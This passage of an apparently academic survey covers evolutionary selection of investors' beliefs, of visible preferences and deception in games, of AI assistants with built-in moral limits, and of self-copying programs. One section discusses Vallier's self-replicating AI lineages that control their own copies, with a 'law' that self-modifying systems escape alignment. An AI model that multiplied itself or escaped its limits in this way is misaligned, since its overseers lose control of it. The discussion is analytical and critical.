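However, the survivor's beliefs also determine prices. Once the patient investor has all the wealth, a claim on heads costs one and a half times as much as a claim on tails, although the two are equally likely to pay. Even selection for accuracy can make prices less accurate. If one investor puts the probability of heads at 0.4, another puts it at 0.6, and they are equally rich and patient, their errors cancel and prices imply the correct 0.5. An equally patient investor who believes 0.55 would ruin both of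 them, and prices would then imply 0.55. Massari's *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* criticizes the standard models because, in them, selecting the most accurate investor destroys the benefit of averaging opposite errors.

### When the score does not decide

The score depends on complete markets. Blume and Easley show that when some claims can't be traded, accurate investors can lose to equally patient investors whose beliefs are wrong. Suppose optimists bid up the price of the only asset. Accurate investors see that it is a poor investment, so they sensibly save less, while the optimists save more and end up with the wealth. With complete markets, accurate investors could have bought cheap claims on the events that the optimists thought unlikely. In a working paper on incomplete markets, Coury finds that a range of beliefs survives whatever the investors' discount factors, and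 that some of these beliefs never approach the truth. Sandroni points out that the market still favours accurate investors with logarithmic utility.

The result also assumes that the total supply of goods stays within fixed limits. If it grew forever, attitudes to risk could matter, because an investor who cares little about getting even richer has less reason to save. The investors in the example never learn, but investors who update their beliefs by the rules of probability can discover the true odds. Among those who do, the market favours the ones who started with fewer possibilities to rule out.

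Selection in complete markets is also harsh, because investors who are sure of a mistaken belief willingly trade away their consumption in the events that actually happen. By the usual standard, these trades are efficient because each investor expected to gain from them. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a different standard for comparing financial markets when beliefs differ, and describes circumstances in which restricting trade would make people better off.

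### Why nobody has to inspect an investor

No one in these markets needs to know what an investor believes or wants. A claim on heads pays the same whoever sold it. An investor who overpays for such claims bears the loss, and one who consumes too much has less to reinvest. Through prices, investors therefore bear the cost of their own choices even when the investors are completely anonymous.

In the machine economy, by contrast, if buyers cannot recognise a self-promoting machine, its price does not reflect the goods that people lose as its copies spread. Selection also has a different effect in the coin-toss economy, where a patient investor takes goods from other investors but does not reduce the total supply, which is fixed.

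Anonymity is harmless for investors only if they honour their promises, since otherwise the buyer of a claim would want to know who sold it. In Dutta and Radner's model, investors must also be able to trust an entrepreneur's announced plan. If they can't observe what the entrepreneur does, they may dismiss any entrepreneur whose losses become too large. Profit maximisers keep limited reserves, so under this rule they will all eventually be dismissed.

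Each investor must also be too small to move prices. Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that firms with market power can benefit from spite. Suppose two firms earn 10 each, and one floods the market, cutting its own profit to 8 and its rival's to 5. It now grows faster than its rival. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002) argue in *What to Maximize If You Must* that many other distorted aims can also be beneficial when competitors can see and respond to each other's aims.

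### Agents that choose how many copies to run

An AI system that earned money and spent it on running more copies of itself would combine an investor's choices with a machine's ability to multiply. Vallier (2025), in *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, calls such a system a strategic replicator, a lineage that has a utility function, controls a budget, and can start and stop copies of itself. An outside process shifts resources towards lineages with higher returns on computing power. Vallier's lineages choose how many copies to run, unlike Ely and Szentes's machines, which follow a fixed copying target.

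Vallier presents seven laws. The law on selection starts from a standard equation for the average fitness of a population:

change in average fitness = variance of fitness + E

The variance term is the gain from shifting resources towards more successful types. E is the average change in each type's own fitness as the mix of types changes. It is negative if the growth of successful types lowers every type's fitness. Vallier assumes that E is never below −γ times the variance, for some γ less than 1. Under this assumption, average fitness cannot fall, and inferior types disappear.

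The argument depends mostly on this assumption. Suppose that agents meet in pairs, and a helper gives up 1 unit of fitness to give its partner 3. Those who don't help always do better by 1, so they take over, and average fitness falls from 2 to 0. If x is the share of helpers, the variance is x(1 − x) and E is −3x(1 − x), so γ would have to be at least 3. In general, γ would have to be at least the partner's gain divided by what the helper gives up. The assumption therefore fails in every case of this kind where helping raises average fitness, and these are the cases where competition does the most harm.

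Another law is that once γ reaches 1, stable equilibria are replaced by endless cycles. Vallier illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors, but the law cannot be true in general. In the helping example γ is 3, and the population settles at no help. With only two types, their shares cannot cycle under these dynamics.

Under the law on alignment, a system free to change anything about itself, including its goals and the rules of selection, can escape from any stable state, so lasting alignment requires limits on what it can change. This follows almost directly from the assumption that every change is possible. The law does not specify how likely an escape is or how long it would take. According to Vallier, a computer has fully checked the proofs of two laws, one on equilibrium across several levels of competition and one on which types can coexist. The proofs of the other five laws,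 including those on selection and alignment, rely on standard mathematical results that the computer took as given. Checking the proofs cannot establish whether real AI systems satisfy the assumptions.

Vallier also argues that good values in AI systems will not last, because less constrained competitors will outgrow the systems that have them. This argument holds only if constraints lower a system's returns. They will if customers pay only for output, but a constrained system could earn more if customers could recognise it and would pay extra for it.

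## Players whose preferences opponents may see

Despite Vallier's argument, good values might last in a competitive population if others could recognise who has them and respond. Economists have studied this possibility since the early 1990s, mostly in models of players who meet in pairs. Unlike a machine with a fixed copying target, which treats everyone alike, these players can look at their partner before deciding what to do.

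### From preferences to payoffs

In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed what economists now call the indirect evolutionary approach. Players act on their preferences, and their actions determine each player's material payoff, such as money or offspring. Preferences that lead to higher material payoffs become more common. For example, someone who enjoys revenge will give up some material payoff to take it. The enjoyment doesn't help a taste for revenge spread, but the taste may still spread if others behave better towards people they know to be vengeful. In Güth and Yaari's example, players know each other's preferences, and a taste for returning good and bad treatment is stable. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) surveys the work that followed.

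*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) varies how likely players are to see each other's preferences. Members of a very large population meet at random in pairs and play a game with a few possible actions. They can have any preferences over the game's outcomes, including self-destructive ones or none at all. Each player sees the partner's exact preferences with probability p and otherwise learns nothing about them. Players adjust their actions much faster than the population's mix of preferences changes, so each player always takes the best action by their own preferences, given what they know and how others play.

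A stable outcome must meet two conditions. All types present must earn the same average material payoff. If a few invaders with other preferences arrive, they must neither earn more than the incumbents nor change the incumbents' play much.

Dekel and colleagues call a strategy efficient if no other strategy gives a higher material payoff when both players use it. This definition is narrower than efficiency in the machine economy because it counts only the two players' payoffs. Two firms that collude to keep prices high play efficiently in this sense, no matter how much their customers lose.

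If players always see each other's preferences (p = 1), every stable outcome is efficient. If they never do (p = 0), every stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the material game, so neither player could earn more by changing only their own action. Also when p = 0, every strict Nash equilibrium, in which any such change would lower that player's payoff, is stable.

These results are for a single population whose members play one another. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) finds that when players come from several populations and see each other's preferences, stability depends heavily on the number of populations and the exact definition of stability. Buyers and machines never switch roles, so they are more like separate populations, and we should be careful about applying the single-population results to them.

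### Cooperators who recognise their own kind

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why it matters whether opponents can see a player's preferences. Two players who cooperate earn 3 each, and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, whatever the partner does, as in the helping example used to test Vallier's law on selection.

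Suppose everyone defects, and a few invaders arrive who value mutual cooperation at 5 instead of 3. They prefer to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. If preferences are visible, the invaders defect against incumbents and earn 1, just as the incumbents do. When two invaders meet, they can cooperate and earn 3. The invaders never do worse than the incumbents and sometimes do better, so universal defection cannot last.

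The invaders' advantage is tiny at first, because they rarely meet one another. If players leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, invaders need about 500,000 generations to become half the population when they start as one in a million, but only about 500 when they start as one in a thousand. A machine with a copying target of 1.1 spreads much more steadily, since it gains 10 per cent a generation however rare it is.

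If preferences are hidden, the invaders cannot recognize each other, so they can only cooperate with everyone or with no one. Those who cooperate with everyone always earn 1 less than defectors, just as the helpers did. Defection is then the only stable outcome, although players may defect without having selfish preferences.

Alger and Weibull point out that preferences can depart from self-interest even when opponents cannot see them, if rare types meet one another more often than they would by chance, for instance because offspring stay near their parents. In this game, rare hidden cooperators do better than defectors if more than a third of their encounters are with each other.

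### Why cooperators have to be strict

When preferences are always visible, universal cooperation can be stable, but only if players tolerate no defection. Otherwise, invaders can succeed by defecting as often as the incumbents tolerate. For example, players who value mutual cooperation at 5 will cooperate with anyone who cooperates at least half the time. An invader who doesn't care about the outcome can cooperate with them 60 per cent of the time and earn 3.4.

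*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) describes preferences that close this gap. Players with these preferences are willing to cooperate with a partner who is certain to cooperate, and prefer to punish anyone else, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means defecting. An invader who sometimes defects then earns at most 1 from each incumbent, so cooperation survives.

But if p is even slightly below 1, this strictness ends all cooperation. Suppose one player in a million sometimes defects. Players who cannot see their partner's preferences are no longer certain that the partner will cooperate, so they defect. Players who can see that their partner is an ordinary incumbent know that the partner may not see theirs and may therefore defect, so they defect too.

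Heller and Mohlin find that in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is never stable when p is below 1. Universal defection is stable only when p is 0, so for values in between, no outcome is stable, and the mix of types and their behaviour would keep changing.

### How a small chance of recognition can be enough

Universal defection fails at every p above 0 because invaders lose nothing by waiting until they recognise each other. Suppose they cooperate only when they see that the partner is another invader. When two invaders meet, each recognises the other with probability p, so they earn

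3p² + 4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p

on average. At p = 0.01 this is 1.02, which is still more than defectors earn. Often only one of the two recognises the other and gives up 1 unit for nothing, but the partner gains 3, and over many meetings each invader is on both sides equally often.

Mutual defection is at least a poor outcome that no one would expect players who see each other to keep. The more surprising result of Dekel and colleagues concerns coordination games, in which matching the partner is best. A strict equilibrium that is stable when preferences are hidden may fail as soon as p rises above 0, however little. For example, suppose that two players who both choose A earn 4 each and two who both choose B earn 1 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose A earns 0 and the other earns 3. Both choosing A and both choosing B are strict equilibria, so at p = 0 a population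 can stay at B forever. Now let invaders choose B unless they recognise one of their own kind, in which case they choose A. When they meet each other, they earn

4p² + 3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + p + 2p²

which is more than 1 for every p above 0.

In other coordination games, one-sided recognition hurts both players. This happens if both earn 0 when they choose differently and 2 or 1 when they match. The same kind of invader then earns 1 − 2p + 3p² with its own kind, which is more than 1 only if p is above two thirds.

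In Theorem 3 of Ely and Szentes, even quite accurate records of output cannot preserve the efficient outcome, because they rarely expose a machine that makes only slightly too many copies. In the model of Dekel and colleagues, by contrast, a player sees an opponent's preferences completely with probability p and otherwise not at all, so a type that differs slightly from the incumbents is as likely to be recognised as one that differs greatly. Their model is therefore less like records of output than like the random program checks that would stop small departures in the machine economy.

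The surprising result also depends on players never misreading the preferences they see, according to Oliver Pardo's *A Note on The Evolution of Preferences* (2015). The published version, *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (2017), shows that if the signal about preferences is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria are stable, no matter how often players receive it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even a few mistakes in recognising opponents can stop a rare mutant from taking over. Suppose invaders always recognise each other but also mistake one defector in 1,000 for an invader. When only one player in a million is an invader, about 999 in every 1,000 apparent invaders are really defectors, so invaders do worse on average by cooperating with them. Invaders fall behind unless they make up more than about one in 2,000 of the population, though a group larger than that could still take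 over.

### Visible bias as a commitment

Invaders can also profit from how incumbents respond when they recognise an invader. In 1960 Thomas Schelling pointed out that people can gain by binding themselves to a course of action if others know they are bound. Visible preferences can have the same effect.

Suppose two partners choose how much effort to put into a project. A partner who puts in x while the other puts in y earns

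(10 − x)x + 0.5xy

so each one's effort makes the other's more productive. Two selfish partners put in about 6.67 each and earn 44.4. The table shows what happens if one partner visibly cares about the other's payoff, giving it some weight compared with a weight of 1 on their own, while the other stays selfish.

| Weight on the other's payoff | Own effort | Selfish partner's effort | Loss from working too hard | Gain from partner's extra effort | Net gain |
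|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.76 | 6.69 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.067 |
| 0.25 | 7.12 | 6.78 | 0.204 | 0.402 | 0.198 |
| 0.50 | 7.59 | 6.90 | 0.846 | 0.872 | 0.026 |
| 1.00 | 8.57 | 7.14 | 3.628 | 2.041 | −1.587 |

A little altruism raises a player's own payoff, even if that player never meets another altruist. The altruist works slightly too hard but loses almost nothing, because small changes in effort hardly matter near the selfish optimum. This loss grows roughly with the square of the altruistic bias, while the gain from the partner's response grows roughly in proportion to the bias, so a small enough bias always produces a net gain. A small excess of copies is beneficial under noisy records for the same mathematical reason.

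Heifetz and colleagues prove that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of bias, some amount of the bias raises a player's material payoff if opponents can see it. Selection by material payoff therefore doesn't lead to a population of pure payoff maximisers. The helpful amount may be negative, so that spite raises the payoff instead of altruism, or pessimism instead of overconfidence.

Alger and Weibull report that in games like the one in the table, the stable weight on the other's payoff is half the number multiplying xy, which can be positive or negative. Here that number is 0.5, so the stable weight is 0.25. If both partners have this weight, each earns about 46.3, which is more than selfish partners earn but less than the 50 they could get. If the number is −0.5, so that each partner's effort hinders the other, the stable weight is −0.25. Both partners are then spiteful and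 earn about 15.5 each, less than the 16 that selfish partners would earn. Visibility lets the bias survive in both cases, but the players earn more than selfish partners only when the number is positive.

A player who visibly always fights can do much more damage. In another of the survey's examples, two players dispute something valuable. If both fight, each loses 1. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter gets 4 and the other nothing. If both yield, they get 2 each. Selfish players fight two thirds of the time and earn 0.67 on average. When an invader always fights and opponents can see that it will, selfish opponents yield and the invader gets 4 from each of them. Such fighters spread until they make up 10 in 13 of the population, at which point both types earn only about 0.15 on average.

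This mixture lasts only if no other preferences are possible. Dekel and colleagues allow every preference over outcomes, which makes the mixture unstable because players who all yielded would earn 2 each. How much visibility helps a population therefore depends on which types can arise. Lotka made the same point about organisms that could capture more energy.

Showing that an outcome is stable also doesn't show that a population would ever reach it. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) works out where a population ends up from a wide range of starting points, but under stronger assumptions. Each pair of types must have only one equilibrium, and repeatedly discarding types that always do worse than some other type must leave only one. In the paper's examples, the bias can still survive when opponents see preferences only some of the time or when signalling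 them lowers a player's payoff.

A bias can benefit a player only if opponents notice it and respond to it. In a decision that affects nobody else, it only makes the player's choices worse. Much the same is true for an investor in a large anonymous market, which helps explain why selection there can reward accurate beliefs.

### Hostility to strangers

In the models so far, players care about what both of them do but not about who the partner is. Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, let preferences depend on the partner's type and keep nearly everything else in the model of Dekel and colleagues. The link between visibility and efficiency then disappears.

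Suppose the incumbents in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate with each other half the time. They earn 2 on average, less than the 3 they would earn by always cooperating. In the original model, invaders could play against incumbents the way incumbents play against each other, and cooperate fully among themselves. The incumbents would see that the invaders were different but would have no reason to treat them differently. But incumbents who dislike strangers defect against every invader, who then earns at most 1 from them, while the incumbents go on earning about 2 from each other. The invaders die out before they can meet each other often enough to benefit from cooperating.

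Herold and Kuzmics show that when preferences are always or almost always visible, this kind of hostility can keep stable any outcome in which both players use the same strategy and earn more than their minmax payoff. The minmax payoff is the lowest payoff an opponent can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, so cooperating one time in ten can be as stable as always cooperating.

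The incumbents in this game only have to notice that a partner isn't one of them, and don't need to understand the invaders. Buyers in the machine economy can likewise protect the efficient outcome by refusing every unfamiliar program. The same rule would protect a bad outcome just as well, because it would shut out newcomers who could improve it.

### Mimics and the price of deception

If cooperators treat each other well, a player benefits from looking like one. A mimic that passes for a cooperator and then defects earns 4 from each cooperator it meets, while cooperators earn 3 from each other. The economist Larry Samuelson raised this objection to the whole approach in 2001. A decade later, he and Arthur Robson wrote that "we cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible", since animals and people often give false signals. They argued that a complete model would have to explain how preferences,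 the signals that reveal them and the responses to those signals evolve together.

In Heller and Mohlin's model, selection acts on the ability to deceive as well as on preferences. Each player has a level of cunning, and higher levels subtract more from the player's payoff. When two players of different levels meet, the more cunning one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If deception fails, or if the players are equally cunning, both see each other's preferences correctly.

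Easy deception doesn't bring back universal defection, because equally cunning players still recognise each other. If the most cunning players treated each other badly, equally cunning invaders could copy their behaviour towards everyone else and cooperate among themselves. Heller and Mohlin show that any stable outcome is still efficient, except in games with ties between payoffs.

An efficient outcome is stable if every level of cunning has an effective cost at least as large as what a player could gain by cheating. The effective cost is k/q, where k is the cost of that level and q is the probability that it deceives the least cunning players. (This result requires that players can punish an opponent, for example by defecting.) In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cheating a cooperator adds 1 to a player's payoff. A level of cunning that costs 0.2 and works one time in ten has an effective cost of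 2, so it isn't worth having. If it works half the time, its effective cost is 0.4, and deceivers invade.

When deception takes too little effort, the Prisoner's Dilemma has no stable outcome. Heller and Mohlin suspect that the population would then cycle between periods when nearly everyone is naive and cooperates and periods when players with different levels of cunning deceive each other.

In some games with ties, cunning can persist even though it is almost entirely wasted. In one example based on rock-paper-scissors, a win adds 1 to a player's payoff and a loss subtracts 1. Having a skill that beats anyone without it also subtracts 1. In one stable population, nearly everyone has the skill and plays evenly against others who have it. Almost all of them give up 1 and gain no advantage, but anyone who dropped the skill would lose nearly every game.

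The model makes deception unrealistically powerful, since victims never learn to discount a convincing story. But it also makes cooperation easier by assuming that equally cunning players see each other's preferences perfectly. If they sometimes fail to, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is unstable even when deception lowers a player's payoff too much to be worthwhile. The reason is the same as for honest players who sometimes cannot see an opponent's preferences.

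Where cooperation is stable, no player is skilled at deception, because all players behave the same way and the skill would use resources without bringing any benefit. If a new method of deception required fewer resources, its users would therefore face players who had never needed to guard against it.

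## AI assistants with visible moral limits

A mimic gains by looking like a cooperator and then defecting. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) considers an AI assistant that prevents this, because anyone who uses it to look cooperative also has to cooperate. Unlike Ely and Szentes's machines, which copy themselves, these assistants spread when people choose to use them, and selection acts on people's preferences.

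### Cooperative people who defect

People meet in random pairs and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with the same payoffs as before: T = 4 for defecting against a cooperator, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating against a defector.

People are either selfish or conditional cooperators. Selfish people care only about material payoffs, so they defect whenever they can. Conditional cooperators get extra satisfaction, b, from mutual cooperation. It doesn't count towards their material payoff, but it is large enough (R + b > T) that they would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one. If b is 2, they value mutual cooperation at 5, as did the invaders who could upset universal defection when preferences were visible. Here preferences are hidden, and people know only the share x of conditional cooperators in the population.

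Without AI, a conditional cooperator who expects the others of their type to cooperate gets 5x by cooperating and 4x + (1 − x) by defecting. Cooperation is worthwhile only if x is at least

κ = (P − S)/(R + b − T + P − S)

which is 1/2 with these payoffs. Below this share everyone defects and earns 1. Both types do equally well, so their shares stay the same. Above it, conditional cooperators can cooperate, but they will still defect if they expect each other to.

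### What the limit adds

Each person picks an assistant to act for them. The moral AI can only cooperate, while the free AI leaves the choice to its user. Both cost nothing, and people see each other's assistants before they act.

Selfish people never pick the moral AI, because it would take away their best move. Conditional cooperators who use the free AI cooperate with users of the moral AI, since they know those users will cooperate too. When x is below κ, they defect against other users of the free AI.

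Suppose nobody uses the moral AI yet. A conditional cooperator who adopts it turns mutual defection into mutual cooperation with others of the same type, a gain of R + b − P, or 4. Against selfish people, the adopter loses P − S, or 1. Adoption is therefore worthwhile if

x(R + b − P) > (1 − x)(P − S)

which simplifies to

x > (P − S)/(R + b − S)

or 1/5 with these payoffs. When conditional cooperators make up between 20 and 50 per cent of the population, the moral AI therefore produces cooperation that would be impossible without it.

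Only some conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI. Its users cooperate with everyone, so if all the other conditional cooperators had adopted it, one more adopter would gain nothing and would be easier to exploit. Adoption rises until conditional cooperators make up a fifth of the free AI's users. If x is the share of conditional cooperators in the whole population, the moral AI's share is then (5x − 1)/4, which is 25 per cent when x is 40 per cent.

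### How the moral AI loses its users

At that point, users of the moral AI earn 3 from each conditional cooperator and nothing from selfish people, for an average of 1.2. Conditional cooperators with the free AI earn 1.5. Selfish people earn 4 from every user of the moral AI and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 1.75. Everyone earns more than they would without AI, but selfish people gain the most and become more common. As conditional cooperators become rarer, fewer of them find the moral AI worth the risk.

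Ao and Wu do not specify how fast this happens. If people leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, the numbers develop as follows:

| Generation | Conditional cooperators | Users of the moral AI | Average payoff of conditional cooperators | Average payoff of selfish people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 25% | 1.31 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 33% | 17% | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 28% | 10% | 1.07 | 1.30 |
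| 3 | 24% | 5% | 1.02 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 21% | 1% | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.01% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The share stops falling at 20 per cent, where nobody wants the moral AI and everyone defects again. Without the moral AI, the share would have stayed at 40 per cent. If the share had started at 70 per cent and people had cooperated whenever they could, it would have fallen to 50 per cent without the moral AI and to 20 per cent with it.

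The outcome resembles Hendrycks's prediction that competition favours AI systems with fewer constraints. But in this model people want the moral AI because of its constraint, and the AI disappears because the population changes.

People are not obviously worse off for having had the moral AI. They earn more while it lasts and no less afterwards. But they lose half of the conditional cooperators, which would matter if a better way to cooperate came along later. The decline in conditional cooperators may also be too slow to matter. If children get their preferences from their parents, five generations take more than a century, and few AI products are likely to last that long. Preferences could change much faster if people pick them up from successful neighbours.

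The mechanism also works without AI, since, as Ao and Wu point out, it applies to any visible commitment that binds only one side. *Institutional Screening and the Sustainability of Conditional Cooperation* (Holdahl and Wu, 2023) studies the same two types in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first. Cooperating first is also a visible commitment, and conditional cooperators are willing to do it only if their share is at least (P − S)/(R + b − S), which is again one fifth. Selection again pushes their share below this level. The moral AI therefore matters most where neither player can move first.

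### Limits that people miss or bypass

In the first extension of the model, each person sees the other's assistant only with probability ρ. A limit that nobody sees exposes its user to exploitation just as much but wins no cooperation in return. The share at which adoption ends rises to

(P − S)/[ρ(R + b − S)]

or 1/(5ρ) here. The formula holds if ρ is above 0.4. Ao and Wu do not fully work out what happens below that, but they show that selfish people still never do worse than conditional cooperators.

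In the second extension, everyone sees the limit, but it fails with probability ε and leaves the user free to choose. Others still cooperate with the user because they expect the limit to hold. When it fails, a conditional cooperator facing the free AI can defect, which is safer because most users of the free AI are selfish. A slightly unreliable moral AI is therefore more attractive than a perfect one, and adoption ends at a lower share:

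(1 − ε)(P − S)/[(1 − ε)(R + b − S) + ε(T − P)]

With these payoffs, the result holds for failure rates below 25 per cent. At higher rates, selfish people might want the moral AI because it attracts cooperation.

| Moral AI | Share of conditional cooperators at which adoption ends |
|---|---|
| Always visible, never fails | 20% |
| Visible 80% of the time | 25% |
| Visible 50% of the time | 40% |
| Fails 10% of the time | 19% |
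| Fails 20% of the time | 17% |

In Ely and Szentes's economy, people are safest when they can see exactly what they are buying. Here, better visibility increases cooperation at first but eventually leaves fewer conditional cooperators.

The model also assumes that conditional cooperators treat a moral AI as they would treat a person who was certain to cooperate. This may not hold, because experiments show that people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial, according to the review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines (2026)*. If conditional cooperators refused to cooperate with the moral AI in one meeting out of five, adoption would end at 25 per cent, the same as if they failed to see the limit that often. It is unclear how much of this reluctance would remain when the AI acts for another person.

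### The right to refuse

The third extension lets people turn down a partner after seeing the partner's assistant. If either person refuses, they don't play, and each gets a fallback payoff o, which is more than S but less than R.

This can remove exploitation completely. Suppose everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Everyone then earns 3. A selfish person who switched to the free AI would find nobody to exploit and get only o. Selfish people therefore keep the moral AI, and since both types earn the same, conditional cooperators stop becoming rarer. This equilibrium is possible for any mix of the two types, even if only one person in a hundred is a conditional cooperator.

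But the right to refuse also allows other equilibria. Suppose the fallback is 0.5 and a fifth of the free AI's users are conditional cooperators, as in the original model. A conditional cooperator with the moral AI can't tell which users of the free AI are selfish, and accepting any of them is worth 5 × 1/5 = 1 on average, more than the fallback. Users of the moral AI therefore accept everyone, and selfish people exploit them as before. Refusal protects people only if they expect nearly everyone with the free AI to be selfish, and this expectation is wrong when many conditional cooperators use it too.

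Raising the fallback payoff to 2 does not solve the problem. There is then an equilibrium in which 40 per cent of the free AI's users are conditional cooperators. Accepting one of the free AI's users is again worth as much as refusing, because 5 × 0.4 = 2. But the material payoff from accepting is only 1.2, so conditional cooperators who accept for the satisfaction of cooperating earn less than those who refuse.

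Selfish people can earn more than conditional cooperators even when nobody exploits anyone. With a fallback payoff of 0.5 and 15 per cent conditional cooperators, there is an equilibrium in which all conditional cooperators use the moral AI and refuse everyone else, while selfish people defect against each other. Conditional cooperators earn 3 when they meet each other but only 0.5 in the other 85 per cent of meetings, for an average of 0.875. Selfish people average 0.925. In the original model, nobody would use the moral AI with so few conditional cooperators, so the right to refuse can extend the decline. Ao and Wu show that selfish people do at least as well as conditional cooperators in every equilibrium, but leave open which equilibrium people would reach.

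### Choosing a partner

Refusing a partner puts people at a disadvantage in this model because they can't look for another. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) lets people keep looking. It defines an outcome as stable if each pair plays an equilibrium and no two people would both prefer to leave their partners and pair up with each other.

Neither paper combines this kind of matching with the moral AI, but the result is easy to work out. Once some people use the moral AI, they prefer each other as partners because this guarantees mutual cooperation. Selfish people with the free AI are left with each other and earn 1, so they switch to the moral AI to earn 3. Both types then earn the same, and the moral AI keeps its users. The decline therefore depends heavily on random matching.

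Partner choice would help conditional cooperators less without the moral AI. Suppose everyone is defecting, and two conditional cooperators want to leave their partners and cooperate with each other. Since preferences are hidden, selfish people can accept the same offer and then defect. Wang and Wu count such a move as viable only if it is worthwhile no matter how the wrong people respond. For conditional cooperators, this requires them to make up at least half of those who might accept, which is κ again. The moral AI removes this obstacle because even a selfish person who accepts has to cooperate.

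Wang and Wu find one kind of preference that does at least as well as any competitor in every game they consider, even when preferences are hidden. People with this preference care about a pair's total payoff, but only if their partner shares the preference. They get no satisfaction from dealing with outsiders, so the risk of meeting an impostor never deters them from looking for their own kind. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they find each other and cooperate. This result assumes that looking for partners doesn't reduce anyone's payoff. It also doesn't cover games where people can earn more alone than in the worst match, such as Ao and Wu's refusal game.

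An entry fee can also bring cooperators together. In Holdahl and Wu's model, an institution charges a group membership fee that only conditional cooperators find worth paying. With the payoffs used here, selfish people would pay up to 2.5 to join and conditional cooperators up to 4. At a fee of 2.5, members keep only 0.5 of the 3 they earn, while selfish people outside earn 1. Members' share of the population grows only if their children get a discount of more than a fifth. Even then, an institution that maximises people's current satisfaction would charge the fee only while conditional cooperators were below a third of the population, so their share would stay near that level. Conditional cooperators could take over only if they valued cooperation more.

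### More types and more selective limits

Adding more types to Ao and Wu's original model would not reverse the direction of selection. As long as matching is random and preferences are hidden, a selfish person can pick the same assistant as anyone else and defect whenever the assistant allows it, so no other type can earn more than a selfish person.

Adding more types would change who disappears first and where the decline stops. The cutoff here is 1/(3 + b), so adoption ends at 20 per cent if b is 2 and at 12.5 per cent if b is 5. If conditional cooperators differed in how much they valued cooperation, those who valued it most would adopt the moral AI first. Selection would then remove them fastest, because they would earn less than the more cautious ones. In the example, users of the moral AI earn 1.2 and other conditional cooperators earn 1.5.

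When people can choose their partners, a mixture of types can last. In one of Wang and Wu's examples, the population is split evenly between two types, and people care about a partner's payoff only if the partner is of the other type. Everyone pairs with someone of the other type and cooperates, and no small group of invaders can do better.

The decline also depends on the moral AI cooperating with everyone. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) compares AI agents that always cooperate with agents that cooperate only with cooperators. These agents are extra players in the population instead of assistants, and people tend to imitate whoever does well. Agents that always cooperate set an example, which works better when people imitate success only loosely. When people follow success closely, it works better to reward only cooperators, as the selective agents do.

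Suppose the moral AI were selective too, and cooperated only with other assistants under the same limit. A selfish person with the free AI would then earn 1 instead of 4 from users of the moral AI, and could earn 3 from them by adopting the moral AI. Both types would have a reason to adopt it as soon as some people had, and nobody would need to refuse a partner. But the assistants would have to verify each other's limits. Ao and Wu note that the Agent2Agent Protocol, an emerging standard for communication between AI agents, requires each agent to provide a card listing its identity, provider, version and capabilities, but the card does not certify what the agent is unable to do.

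## Experiments with programs and language models selected on what can be measured

Nobody seems to have built even a small version of Ely and Szentes's economy, in which self-copying producers run on priced energy and buyers see only imperfect records of their output. Their result on noisy records therefore has no direct test. But researchers have run experiments that each include part of the theory. In some, programs compete for processor time. In others, AI agents have to raise money before they can reproduce, or language models learn from the choices of an audience that cannot check what the models write.

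### Programs that earn processor time

Avida is a simulated world of small computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors. Researchers at Caltech created it in 1993. According to *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, no program in Avida can survive without processor time, which is therefore the equivalent of electricity. *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* (2016) counts each instruction that a program executes as a unit of energy. Avida has a fixed number of places for programs. According to *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017), a program runs faster if it can do any of nine logical calculations.

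In *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014), 400 programs together execute 12,000 instructions per unit of time, or 30 each on average. Suppose that copying takes 300 instructions, and that one program runs another 30 for a calculation that doubles its share of processor time relative to the others. That program executes about 60 instructions per unit of time and copies itself every 5.5 units, while the others need 10, so its descendants take over the population.

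Once every program does the calculation, each again gets 30 instructions per unit of time and needs 11 units to copy itself, which is longer than at the start. But a program that dropped the calculation would now get only about 15 instructions per unit and need 20 units. If the researcher stopped rewarding the calculation, programs that skipped it would copy themselves every 10 units and displace the rest.

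When machines share a pool of energy, giving away output puts a machine at a disadvantage. Avida removes this disadvantage by rewarding useful work with energy. The system checks each answer automatically, so the researcher doesn't have to read any program. But the same reward would not help a machine with a copying target of 1, because it never makes a second copy.

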